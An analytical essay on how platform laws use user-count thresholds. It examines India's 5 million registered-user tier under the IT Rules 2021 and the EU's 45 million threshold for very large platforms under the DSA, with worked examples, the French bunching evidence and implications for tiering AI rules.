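# User-count thresholds in platform law and what they imply for tiering AI obligations

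## How size thresholds work and why laws use them

A size threshold is a number, such as a count of users, revenue or staff, above which a law imposes extra duties. Tax and labor laws have used size thresholds for decades, and legislators have more recently added them to platform laws, which govern social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online services built on what their users post or look for. India reserves its heaviest duties for social media services with 5 million registered users in the country, the European Union for services that reach 45 million people there each month, and the United Kingdom combines user numbers with features of the service. Services above the threshold form the law's upper tier. Legislators drafting rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now use thresholds based on other numbers, and platform laws are the closest record they have of how thresholds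 work in practice.

Lawmakers usually justify size thresholds by a platform's reach. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main platform law, in 2020, it argued that once a platform's users amount to a significant share of the EU's population, its risks have a "disproportionately negative impact". *Regulating Internet Services by Size* (Goldman and Miers, 2021), a short essay on how to draft laws with size thresholds, cites that passage and adds that where a few firms hold most of the market, focusing on the largest may also let a regulator achieve the most for its effort. (Eric Goldman teaches law at Santa Clara University; Jess Miers worked on policy at Google at the time and wrote in a personal capacity.)

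Another reason for size thresholds is the cost of compliance. A large firm already has a compliance department to handle the paperwork and can raise money easily, but the same paperwork can keep a newcomer out of the market or stop it from ever making a profit. Goldman and Miers also appeal to fairness, the principle behind progressive income tax.

These reasons do not all support the same measure. If the concern is reach, the law should count users, but if it is ability to pay, the law should use revenue or profit. A service can rank high on one measure and low on the other, as Wikipedia does with its enormous audience and very little money. Goldman and Miers conclude that no design is best for every purpose. They also doubt that laws should use size thresholds at all, at least for Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. They argue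 that a good rule should apply to everyone and a bad one to nobody. That is persuasive for a liability shield, which costs a small site nothing, but much less so for a yearly audit, which may be reasonable for a giant and ruinous for a site with three employees.

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold looks like a single figure, but a legislator has to settle seven things before it works:

1. the metric, meaning what the law counts;
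2. the level at which the extra duties begin;
3. who does the measuring;
4. the period over which they measure;
5. who decides that a firm is over the line;
6. how a firm can contest that result;
7. how a firm that shrinks gets out again.

Most public argument about thresholds is about the level, but problems often come from how users are counted over time and when obligations begin. A 2021 bill in the US House of Representatives, for example, would have narrowed Section 230 except for services with 10 million or fewer monthly visitors in at least three of the preceding twelve months. Read literally, this would exempt a service that drew 100 million visitors a month for nine months and 10 million or fewer in the other three. Goldman and Miers recommend averaging user numbers over at least a year, to smooth out holidays and one-off viral successes, and giving a firm time to comply after it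 first crosses the threshold. Without that grace period, a growing firm has to pay for compliance before it reaches the threshold, which it may never do.

Platforms usually count their own users, but the EU has not yet settled how they should do so. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter (2026) reported in August that the lack of a clear method could determine whether smaller services and hybrid services (those with only some functions covered by the law) cross the threshold of 45 million users.

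How a law places a firm in the upper tier affects how the firm can contest it. Under some laws, the duties apply as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, and the firm has to notice this itself. Others require a regulator to formally designate a named service or firm as belonging to the upper tier, which gives the firm a specific decision to challenge in court. A law can also treat the number as a rebuttable presumption, so that a firm that crosses it is in the upper tier unless it proves that it does not belong there. Rules for leaving the tier matter most for services near the threshold, which would move in and out at every count if there were no waiting period.

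### What to count

Goldman and Miers find a flaw in each metric a law could use to measure size. Employee headcount is easy to report, but online services can add millions of users without adding staff. Some rely on volunteer moderators, as Wikipedia and Reddit do, and others hire outside contractors who aren't on the payroll. Market value, the total price of a company's shares, reflects what investors expect of the future, so a small firm with promising prospects can outrank a large industrial company. Revenue is better because listed companies publish audited figures and it gives some indication of a company's capacity to bear costs. But it covers the whole company rather than just the service that causes the problem, so a newspaper with a comment section would look like a very large host of user comments if the law counted all the newspaper's income.

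Usage comes closest to measuring reach, but it is the hardest to define and measure. Registered accounts include bots, spam accounts and accounts that their owners abandoned years ago. Page views don't show how many people use a service. Companies also define monthly active users differently. Facebook's definition covered registered users who logged in and visited its site, app or Messenger in the last 30 days, while Twitter's also included people who came through text messages or other companies' apps. Hardly anyone audits these figures. It can also be unclear what counts as a single service. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a law might count users of the whole group, Gmail alone, everything at google.com, or only news.google.com.

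They propose combining metrics, so that the duties apply only to a service that exceeds every threshold, for example in both users and revenue. This reduces the number of services caught by mistake, but it can only shrink the upper tier, so a harmful service with a large audience and no income is excluded from it. In *New Essay*, a blog post about the essay, Goldman (2021) put the number of state and federal bills that defined large services that year at "dozens or hundreds" and called their drafting "uniformly garbage".

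Unlike platform law, AI law also uses training compute as a metric. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a developer can calculate it before the model has any users.

A serious objection to counting users is that many services don't track their visitors closely enough to do it. In *Three Sizes Fit Some*, Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2023) argues that the DSA's drafters had YouTube and Facebook in mind and assumed that every service did. The search engine DuckDuckGo sets no unique cookies and keeps no search histories by design, so it estimated its EU users by applying a survey estimate of how often an average person searches to an estimate of its total EU searches. Wikipedia had to guess how many devices each visitor uses, and worked from worldwide figures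 for 2018. It was also unsure whether the English and Spanish Wikipedias were one service or two.

Tushnet's example is the Archive of Our Own, a volunteer-run fan fiction site. She works with the nonprofit behind it, so she is an interested party. In early 2023 the site had over 4.7 million registered users and about two billion page views a month, on a budget of under $300,000 a year. It records the date a user logs in but not later visits under the same login, which can last for months, so any figure for monthly users is accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude. The site could count more accurately by tracking people more closely, but it would be odd for European law to encourage that.

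Tushnet's deeper point is that the harms the DSA targets mostly come from services that profile their users and profit from keeping them scrolling. A service that cannot count its users cannot manipulate them in that way either, so she sees little reason to put it in the upper tier. This argument is strong against duties aimed at recommendation algorithms but weaker against duties aimed at illegal content, which can spread on a site that keeps no user profiles. Borrowing an idea from Daphne Keller of Stanford and the journalist Mike Masnick, Tushnet proposes that legislators check a draft law against a "test suite" of perhaps fifty different services, from Zoom to the knitting site Ravelry, before they pass it. They could then exempt services that lack the features the drafters assumed, or write different rules for them.

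### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Tushnet's examples are cases of over-inclusion, in which the law covers services that pose little of the risk it targets. A law can also be under-inclusive, missing services that pose much of that risk. A user count can lead to both errors because it is a proxy for harm, which also depends on other factors. In a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Broughton Micova concludes that a simple count of individual users may not be enough to identify the platforms that pose a systemic risk. She wants designation to take account of systems at the level of each member state and of how interconnected a platform is. For example, a platform that dominated public life in a country of 5 million people but had few users elsewhere would fall far short of the EU's threshold of 45 million users.

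A lower threshold misses fewer services that matter but covers more that don't, and a higher one does the reverse.

### Bunching

Firms also react to thresholds. Goldman and Miers expect some to split into subsidiaries or spread their traffic over several domain names, and others to sell themselves to an incumbent that already has the compliance staff. A cluster of firms just below a threshold, known as bunching, suggests that firms are avoiding it.

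The best-known case is French labor law, which requires a firm with 50 employees to set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other things. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, far fewer manufacturing firms had 50 employees than 49. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

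They then worked back from the shape of the distribution to the cost of the rules. Without the rules, the number of firms of size *n* falls off roughly as *n* to the power −β, a pattern known as a power law, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The 50-employee rules break the line. Too many firms sit just below the threshold and too few just above it, and beyond about 59 employees the line resumes with the same slope but lower down, as if multiplied by a factor *T*. The size of that drop reveals the cost:

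*T* = τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ))

Here τ is the factor by which the rules raise the cost of every worker once a firm passes the threshold, and θ describes how quickly returns diminish as one manager runs a larger firm. Garicano and colleagues estimated β at about 1.8 and took θ = 0.8 from earlier work. These values gave τ = 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, which implies about 9% fewer firms at each size above the threshold than an unbroken line would have. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. The tax figure depends heavily on θ, ranging from 0.7% to 5.9% across the values they tried.

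All this depends on firms declaring their size accurately, and many did not. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) finds that the spike at 49 employees disappears when firm size is calculated from payroll records, which employers file for every worker and cannot easily falsify. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than their payroll records showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. The share of all firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50, but did not jump when actual size did.

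Firms risked little by declaring a false figure. The declared figure normally had no effect on a firm's tax bill, so tax inspectors had no reason to check it. It was also not the legal test, which counted full-time equivalents and was met once a firm had 50 or more for twelve months out of three years. But employees and unions could not calculate the legal figure, and Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, point out that a union looking for firms without a works council could use only the declared one.

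Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating and thought it minor, citing heavy penalties and some 2,190 inspectors. They also pointed to real changes near the threshold, such as higher investment per worker. But under-reporting headcount would produce the same pattern, since it spreads the same investment over fewer declared workers. The payroll evidence seems stronger, and it makes the 3.4% estimate hard to rely on, because that estimate assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules. The bunching is real either way, but it is unclear whether firms limited their growth or only under-reported their headcount. For platforms, under-reporting seems more likely, because a website can choose how to count its visitors but cannot easily turn them away, whereas a firm can decline to hire a fiftieth worker.

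### Four services and one line

Suppose a country has four online services that together cause 100 units of harm. The figures are invented, and the example assumes a reliable measure of the harm each service causes, which would be very hard to get in practice.

| Service | Monthly users | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Video app | 60 million | 70 |
| Encyclopedia | 50 million | 2 |
| Knitting site | 9 million | 3 |
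| Forum for swindlers | 6 million | 25 |

A threshold of 45 million users covers the video app and the encyclopedia. Together they account for 72 units of harm, but only 2 of those come from the encyclopedia. The threshold misses the forum, which does over three times as much harm per user as the video app. Raising it to 55 million excludes the encyclopedia but still misses the forum. Lowering it to 5 million covers all four services and all the harm, but the knitting site then has to pay for an audit. No threshold separates the harmful services from the nearly harmless ones, because the forum has fewer users than both the encyclopedia and the knitting site. A regulator who had reliable figures for each service's harm would not need user counts.

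The owner of the video app can avoid the 45 million threshold by splitting the app into two services with 30 million users each, which leaves only the encyclopedia covered. A law that added up users across a whole corporate group would prevent this, but it would also cover every small service that a large group owns.

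## India's threshold of 5 million registered users

India's threshold comes from the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, known as the IT Rules 2021, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published on 25 February 2021. The Rules cover every "intermediary", the Indian legal term for a business that stores or passes on other people's data, from telecom operators to cybercafes. They place further duties on any "significant social media intermediary" (SSMI). The ministry set the threshold for significance a day later in a separate notification, at fifty lakh (5 million) registered users in India, or about 0.4% of the population. It can therefore change the number without amending the Rules.

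The threshold applies only to social media intermediaries, which are services whose sole or primary purpose is to let users interact online. According to MeitY's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (October 2021), a guide with no legal force, this definition normally excludes search engines, email, online storage and services built around commercial transactions. In April 2021 a Delhi High Court judge treated Google as a significant social media intermediary (SSMI) in a case about photographs on a pornographic site, and Google appealed on the ground that a search engine is not social media.

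The extra duties took effect on 26 May 2021, three months after the notification. As the Rules are worded, the three months run from the notification, not from the date a firm crosses the threshold, so a service that reaches 5 million accounts today gets no grace period. Goldman and Miers warn legislators about this gap.

### The Rule 4 duties

Rule 4 requires an SSMI to appoint three officers who live in India. The chief compliance officer is responsible for the firm's compliance with the law, the nodal contact person is available to the police around the clock, and the resident grievance officer handles users' complaints. The compliance officer must be a senior employee and can be personally liable in proceedings over users' posts if the firm neglects its duties. A parent company may appoint the same officers for several of its services.

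An SSMI must also have a physical address in India and publish a monthly report on the complaints it received, what it did about them, and how many links it removed through automated monitoring. It puts the report on its own site and does not file it with the ministry, which has not prescribed a format.

Rule 4(4) requires SSMIs only to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find images of rape and child sexual abuse. The Supreme Court of India's order of 15 October in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026) set out a framework for detecting and removing child abuse material, including a national database of known files and web addresses.

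Rule 4(2) has caused the most trouble. It requires SSMIs that mainly provide messaging to identify the "first originator" of a message in India when a court or authorized official orders it. The order must concern a serious matter, such as national security, public order, rape or child abuse, and the authorities may issue it only if less intrusive means won't work.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company has no text to search. The ministry's suggested answer is a hash, a short string that a formula computes from the message. Identical messages always give the same hash. One way to build such a system would work like this:

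1. The sender's phone computes the hash before it encrypts the message, and sends both to the company.
2. The company stores the hash with the account and the time.
3. The police bring a copy of an unlawful message, and the company computes its hash.
4. The company looks up the earliest Indian account with a matching record.

Nobody decrypts anything, so in a narrow sense MeitY is right that this leaves encryption intact. But the company cannot know in advance which message the police will ask about, so it has to keep a record for every message. Anyone who holds those records can also check whether a given person sent a given text. The method is also easy to defeat. Adding a full stop to a rumor before forwarding it changes the hash completely, so a search for the altered version leads to the person who added the full stop. Someone who copies a message from another app would also be identified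 as its originator.

A size threshold is also a poor fit for this duty, because a person who wants to avoid tracing can move to a messaging app with 4 million Indian accounts.

### Safe harbour as the penalty

Under Rule 7, a firm that breaks Rule 4 loses its safe harbour, the protection from liability for users' content that Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 gives to intermediaries. The Rules contain no fine for the breach. A platform with safe harbour is generally not liable for a defamatory post unless it ignores a court order or government notice to remove it. If it loses that protection, the victim can sue the platform and the police can name it in a criminal case, though they would still have to prove the offense.

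The penalty therefore has little to do with the breach. A firm without a grievance officer risks liability for every post on its service, which could cost it nothing or ruin it, depending on what its users write and who complains.

The protection lapses under the Rules without any official formally removing it. A court would consider whether it had lapsed on a given day only when hearing a case about a particular post.

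### Counting accounts

The guide defines registered users as those who have created an account with the service. That is all the official guidance there is on counting. It doesn't mention activity, so abandoned accounts count too. It also leaves several practical matters open:

- whether a person with three accounts counts once or three times;
- whether "in India" depends on the phone number, the internet address or what the user typed into a profile;
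- whether a closed account still counts while the firm keeps its registration data, which the Rules require for 180 days;
- on what date a firm should count, and what happens if the total later falls below 5 million.

The one real advantage of counting accounts is that any service that has them can do it by querying its own database. The EU's measure also covers people without accounts, and DuckDuckGo and Wikipedia could only estimate it.

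A count of registered users can misrepresent a service's reach. Suppose a largely abandoned social network has 6 million Indian accounts, of which 200,000 are still in use, and a video site has 4 million accounts and 30 million viewers who never log in. Only the social network would be a significant social media intermediary (SSMI). Accounts also accumulate, so a declining service may stay in the upper tier for years unless it deletes dormant accounts.

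The choice of metric made no difference for the largest platforms. When the threshold came out, The Pioneer reported figures of 530 million for WhatsApp, 448 million for YouTube, 410 million for Facebook, 210 million for Instagram and 17.5 million for Twitter. The newspaper variously called these users, subscribers, clients and account holders, but even Twitter's figure was more than three times the threshold. The metric can only matter for services near 5 million, and least is known about those services.

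### Who is in the upper tier

The government does not designate SSMIs, and there seems to be no official register of them. In *Removal of Safe Harbour Immunity to Twitter*, MeitY's written answer to parliament in July 2021, the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said that the ministry keeps no register of intermediaries because the law doesn't require one, and that it learns of non-compliance when a user reports it.

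On 26 May 2021, the day the duties began, MeitY (2021) asked platforms for the names of their officers and the status of their compliance. Any firm that did not consider itself an SSMI had to explain why and, as NDTV reported, give the number of registered users on each of its services. The ministry doesn't appear to have published any figures it received. Its power to demand them later is also doubtful. Under its own reading of Rule 4(9), it can ask about an SSMI's handling of complaints but typically not for commercially sensitive information, and a firm might well say that this includes its number of accounts.

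There is no register, only a few partial lists. The July 2021 answer named Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn, WhatsApp, ShareChat, Telegram, Koo and MyGov, followed by "etc." MyGov is the government's own site for consulting citizens. BOOM, a fact-checking site, reported that the government also counted JioChat and gave parliament compliance data for only six services: YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Koo and Twitter.

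The nearest thing to an official list today is a page of contacts kept by the Grievance Appellate Committee, the government body that hears users' appeals against platforms' decisions. It has eleven entries under the heading "SSMI". Eight cover services the government had already named in 2021. The others are Snapchat, the question-and-answer site Quora and the short-video app Josh. Koo, which shut down in 2024, and MyGov are no longer listed.

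The mid-sized services on record are mostly ones that complied. GigaLaw's *Social Media Firms, But Not Twitter, Comply with India's New IT Rules* cites a TechCrunch report that the Indian startups ShareChat and Koo had complied at least partly by the May 2021 deadline. Reddit, Discord and Signal appear on none of these lists. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have fewer than 5 million Indian accounts, concluded that they fall outside the definition, or just kept quiet. Google's case was about what its service does, and there is no public record of a firm disputing its status over its number of accounts.

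Because there is no register, some official statements are hard to interpret. The Statesman's *Precise count of social media platforms not possible, says IT Ministry* also reported a minister's assurance that all SSMIs were publishing their monthly reports. The minister can only have meant the SSMIs the ministry knew about.

There is no published evidence that any firm has gamed the count by deleting dormant accounts or splitting a service in two, or that services bunch below 5 million. This is weak reassurance because Indian firms keep their user counts private. Researchers found the bunching in France because the tax authorities had every firm's declared headcount. In India, outsiders cannot distinguish a service with 4.9 million accounts from one with 5.1 million that has chosen not to disclose its count.

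### Rule 6

Rule 6 is meant for small but dangerous services, like the swindlers' forum in the first section. It lets the central government order an intermediary that is not an SSMI to comply with some or all of Rule 4. The government must give written reasons, and can make the order only if the service allows information to be published or transmitted in a way that may create a "material risk of harm" to India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, or public order. In judging the risk, the government considers whether users can interact and whether content can spread widely. Interaction need not be the service's main purpose, so the rule can reach a game or a marketplace that would never qualify as an SSMI.

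The threshold of 5 million registered users is a default, and the government can add a smaller service by issuing a reasoned order. This is a sensible way to address under-inclusion. But the harms that can justify such an order are mostly harms to the state, so a small site that specializes in fraud or in intimate images posted without consent would be hard to fit under any of them.

There appears to be no public record of the government using Rule 6. In May 2023 it took the blunter step of blocking 14 small messaging apps, including Briar, Element and Threema, because militants in Jammu and Kashmir were said to use them. Officials complained that the apps had no representatives in India. A Rule 6 order would have required them to appoint some. The government could block the apps without the firms' cooperation, but a firm with no staff or revenue in India could have ignored a Rule 6 order,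 since it hardly needed the safe harbour it would lose.

### Twitter in 2021

Twitter was the only large platform that openly missed the May deadline. In February it had resisted orders to block accounts during the farmers' protests, and on 24 May Delhi police visited its offices after it labelled a post by a ruling-party spokesman "manipulated media". When the Rule 4 duties began two days later, Twitter had none of the three officers in place.

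The ministry sent Twitter what it called a final notice on 5 June. A lawyer had petitioned the Delhi High Court about the missing grievance officer, and in early July the ministry told the court that Twitter had lost its immunity by failing to comply. Twitter named interim officers, then told the court that its compliance officer was a "contingent worker" hired through a contractor. The judge refused to accept this arrangement. Twitter then made permanent appointments, and on 10 August the government told the court that Twitter appeared to be complying.

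In July, members of parliament asked MeitY what criteria it had used to decide to remove Twitter's immunity. MeitY replied by listing the missing officers and citing Rule 7. It did not mention a separate decision, and the Rules did not require one. No court seems to have settled whether Twitter was in fact without protection between 26 May and August.

The uncertainty still affected Twitter. In June, police in Uttar Pradesh opened a case over a video of an assault on an elderly Muslim man, named Twitter in it and summoned the head of its Indian business. Twitter was already hiring when the Karnataka High Court threw out the summons in July.

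That dispute is over, and the appellate committee lists a grievance contact for X, formerly Twitter. X later challenged the government's takedown notices, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed that challenge in September 2025.

### WhatsApp's challenge to tracing

WhatsApp appointed its officers and publishes its reports. It objected only to tracing, and sued in the Delhi High Court just before the deadline to have Rule 4(2) struck down. It argued that the rule would force it to keep a record of every message to trace a few, which would violate the constitutional right to privacy, and that the ministry had exceeded its powers under the Act. The government replied that privacy has limits, that tracing is a last resort, and that a company which forbids its users to share certain content ought to be able to find out who shares it.

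The case has made little progress. In March 2024 the Supreme Court consolidated the challenges to the Rules in the Delhi High Court, and a month later WhatsApp's lawyer told the judges there that the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption. *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026), an August article for the legal news site LiveLaw, describes the petition as still pending, more than five years after WhatsApp filed it. Rule 4(2) is still law, but WhatsApp has kept its encryption. In 2023 a trial court in Tripura ordered WhatsApp to trace a forged resignation letter in the name of the state's chief minister, but the state's High Court stayed the order.

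### What the 2026 amendments added

On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended the Rules to deal with deepfakes and other "synthetically generated information", and the changes took effect ten days later. According to a client summary by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026), SSMIs must now require users to declare whether what they post is synthetic, verify that the declaration is accurate, and make sure that synthetic content carries a label. Verifying declarations is much harder for a platform than collecting them.

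The changes for platforms below the threshold were at least as heavy. Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) reported that platforms now have two hours to act on complaints about nudity, sexual imagery, impersonation and morphed images, down from 24. They have three hours to remove unlawful posts after a valid order from a court or the government, down from 36. Both deadlines are in Rule 3, which applies regardless of how many users a platform has.

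This is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a size threshold. A two-hour deadline requires having someone on duty overnight. Facebook already does, but a forum with two moderators does not, so the threshold no longer spares small services the duty that would hurt them most. The SSMI tier still sets extra duties for large services on officers, reports, tracing and labels, but the removal deadline is now the same for services of every size.

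### Leverage over large platforms

The government said in 2021 that it had split platforms by size to spare new ones compliance work. Embassy of India, Cairo's *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules*, a copy of the official press release, describes the intended oversight as "soft-touch". The other reason for the tier was access to redress. The large platforms had hundreds of millions of Indian users who, the ministry argued, had nowhere to take a complaint. A woman whose intimate pictures were circulating on a foreign service, for example, needed someone in the country to answer her.

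Critics respond that the police can also reach any officer whom users can reach. In June 2021, three United Nations special rapporteurs wrote to the government, warning among other things that companies threatened with liability would take down lawful posts to be safe. The employee who is personally liable lives in India, while the people who decide the company's policy are in California.

The critics seem right about the leverage, since Twitter held out for about ten weeks and then gave the government what it wanted. But the threshold explains only part of the government's leverage. The police summoned the head of Twitter's Indian business, who held none of the Rule 4 posts. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) criticizes takedown notices as opaque and hard to contest, and these notices rest on Section 79(3)(b) of the Act, which applies to intermediaries of every size. In June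 2026, the government blocked Telegram nationwide ahead of a re-run of the national medical entrance exam, using Section 69A, which has no size threshold either. Telegram was on the SSMI list. It told the Delhi High Court that it had promptly removed objectionable content, according to The Week's *Delhi HC reserves verdict on Telegram’s plea against ban* (2026). The court dismissed its challenge on 19 June.

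The tier ensured that the biggest firms would have someone in the country whom the government could pressure, and it also gave users a grievance officer. A narrower rule could have required a local complaints office without imposing personal liability, and the government has not explained why that would have been insufficient.

India's newer proposals depend less on user counts. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August that the ministry may make its advisories and guidelines binding on intermediaries generally. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported in November that officials want to end automatic safe harbour protection for any social media service that uses algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts. Only peer-to-peer messaging services that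 don't interfere with content would keep it. The talks are at an early stage, and the change would need an amendment to the Act. In its reported form, it would remove automatic protection from a network with 50,000 users and a ranked feed, but not from WhatsApp's private messaging, which has a hundred times as many users as the SSMI threshold.

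## The EU's 45 million threshold: counting and designating services

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the heaviest duties begin only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated a service, whereas India leaves firms to work out whether they belong in the upper tier. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly active recipients over six months, counting people in the EU who use a service or are exposed to its content. The Commission designates a service above it as either a very large online platform (VLOP), such as a social network, marketplace or app store, or a very large online search engine (VLOSE).

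### Article 33 step by step

The procedure is in Articles 24 and 33 of the DSA, whose adopted text the Council of the European Union published in 2022:

1. Platforms and search engines publish their average at least every six months, starting on 17 February 2023.
2. The Commission or the national regulator can ask for an updated figure and the data behind it. A national regulator that thinks a service has reached 45 million must tell the Commission.
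3. The Commission checks the service against the threshold. It can use the published figure, data it has requested, or "any other information available".
4. If it relies on anything but the published figure, it gives the provider 10 working days to respond.
5. It adopts a decision designating the service, and the extra duties apply four months after it notifies the provider.
6. If the service stays below 45 million for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must end the designation. The duties lapse four months later.

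A provider can't avoid designation by not publishing its user count, because the Commission may use other sources. It can dispute the count, but it can't avoid designation under Article 33 by arguing that its service is harmless. The Commission also can't designate a service with 10 million users because it is dangerous, whereas India's government can use Rule 6 to impose extra obligations on a risky service below India's threshold.

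The 45 million threshold represents 10% of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more (about 22 million people) from its 2020 level. The population has grown by 2.7 million so far, according to the Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the review of the threshold that the DSA required by November 2025.

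The Commission may also lay down a binding method for counting recipients, but it has not done so. It issued non-binding guidance on 1 February 2023, sixteen days before the first figures were due. Providers therefore choose their own method. The law firm summary *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act*, by Mason Hayes & Curran, notes that platforms often count only people who stay for a minimum time, which varies from 3 to 45 seconds, so some platforms count a person who visits for 20 seconds and others do not.

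A designated service has to:

- assess the risks it creates every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children;
- take proportionate measures to reduce those risks;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not profile the user;
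- keep a public, searchable archive of its advertisements;
- give regulators and approved researchers access to data;
- run a compliance department that is independent of its operations.

A designated service also pays the Commission an annual supervisory fee and may have to follow its orders in a crisis. An audit or an advertising archive is expensive even for a service with 45 million users, so services near the threshold have the most to gain from a low count.

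### From 19 services to 28

The first designations came quickly. Lacourt (2023), in *DSA*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, records that the Commission designated 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023, 67 days after the first figures were due. The European Commission keeps a public table of designations and enforcement, which it last updated on 6 November 2026. It gives this record:

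| Date | Services designated or removed | Number in force |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | AliExpress, Amazon Store, App Store, Bing, Booking.com, Facebook, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Wikipedia, X (then Twitter), YouTube, Zalando | 19 |
| 20 December 2023 | Pornhub, Stripchat, XVideos | 22 |
| 26 April 2024 | Shein | 23 |
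| 31 May 2024 | Temu | 24 |
| 10 July 2024 | XNXX | 25 |
| 27 May 2025 | Stripchat removed | 24 |
| 26 January 2026 | WhatsApp | 25 |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox | 28 |

The counting method hardly matters for most of these services. Eighteen of the 28, including YouTube at 416.6 million, report more than 90 million users, so they would stay in the upper tier even if they had counted everyone twice. The method matters for the other ten, which include Roblox at 46.6 million, WhatsApp at 51.7 million and Reddit at 57.2 million.

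Most of the figures are the providers' own, and the table does not date them. Temu's entry is 75 million, although Temu reported about 93.7 million in October 2024. Booking.com's entry is only "above 45", with a note that the Commission may still take action over the reporting duty. LinkedIn gives 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, which can't be added because one person can make many visits.

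The DSA counts each service separately, so Google has five designated services and Meta three. It can also count only part of a service. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), the designation rests on Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience. Private messaging stays outside the platform rules, however many people use it. India, by contrast, counts every WhatsApp account, and its most contested duty, tracing, applies only to private messages.

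The table also lists what the Commission has done about each service. It has opened formal proceedings against 13 of the 29 services it has ever designated, including seven of the first 19 and all six that it added between December 2023 and July 2024. Wikipedia's entry shows no action after its designation in 2023, not even a request for information. This is weak evidence of over-inclusion, since a regulator with limited staff has to pick its targets and may not have reached a service yet.

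### How long Temu and Shein took

Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping app, opened its EU marketplace in April 2023, the month the Commission made its first designations. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, about 13 months later, and the resulting duties applied from the end of September 2024. By October, Temu was reporting more than twice the threshold of 45 million users.

Shein sold clothes in Europe as an ordinary retailer, which the DSA's platform rules do not cover, until it let other traders sell on its site in June 2023. It reported 108 million recipients in February 2024, and the Commission designated it on 26 April, about ten months after the marketplace opened. Because Shein already had so many European shoppers, its marketplace was probably above 45 million recipients almost from the start. If so, the procedure, rather than the time it took to grow, caused most of the delay.

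Some delay is built into the arithmetic. Suppose a new marketplace starts from nothing and gains 7.5 million monthly users every month. It has 45 million in month 6, but its six-month average is still far lower. In month *t*, once it has been open for six months, the average is

7.5 × (*t* − 2.5) million

In month 8 this gives 41 million, so a figure published then puts the marketplace below the threshold. The next figure is due in month 14. If the Commission then takes two months to decide, as it did with Shein, the designation comes in month 16 and the duties apply in month 20, when the marketplace has 150 million users. The Commission can ask for an updated figure sooner, but it first has to notice the growth.

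Temu's designation took less time than the enforcement that followed. The Commission designated Temu 13 months after its marketplace opened, sent its first request for information four weeks later, opened proceedings in October 2024 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026, 24 months after designation. Temu also had to follow the DSA's ordinary marketplace rules from February 2024, such as checking who its traders were, because those rules apply without designation.

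### Pornhub's 33 million

Pornhub's case depends on whether its reported user count was right. Mangin noted in *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation to publish* that Pornhub reported 33 million users in February 2023. The Commission still designated it on 20 December. The Commission's table lists Pornhub as "above 45" million, a figure the Commission determined itself, and gives no exact number.

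According to Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA*, which draws on reporting by the news service MLex, the Commission judged Pornhub's figure unreliable and turned to data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. Similarweb puts Pornhub's EU audience at around 75 million.

Digital Journal reported that Aylo, Pornhub's owner, put its user count at 32 million for January 2024 and said that the Commission "erred in its calculation of our user numbers". Aylo sued the Commission on 1 March 2024. The EU General Court's interim measures order, *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024), lists four grounds: three concern Article 33 and one concerns the public advertising archive. Aylo asked the court to suspend only the archive duty while the case ran. It lost, and its appeal failed on 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's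 *Court of Justice dismissed Aylo appeal in lawsuit challenging designation*. The duties have applied throughout, because a legal challenge does not by itself suspend a designation.

At a hearing in November 2025, Aylo argued that the Commission had relied on flawed data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status*). It wants Similarweb's figures to face the same scrutiny as Aylo's own. The case was still pending in February 2026, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026).

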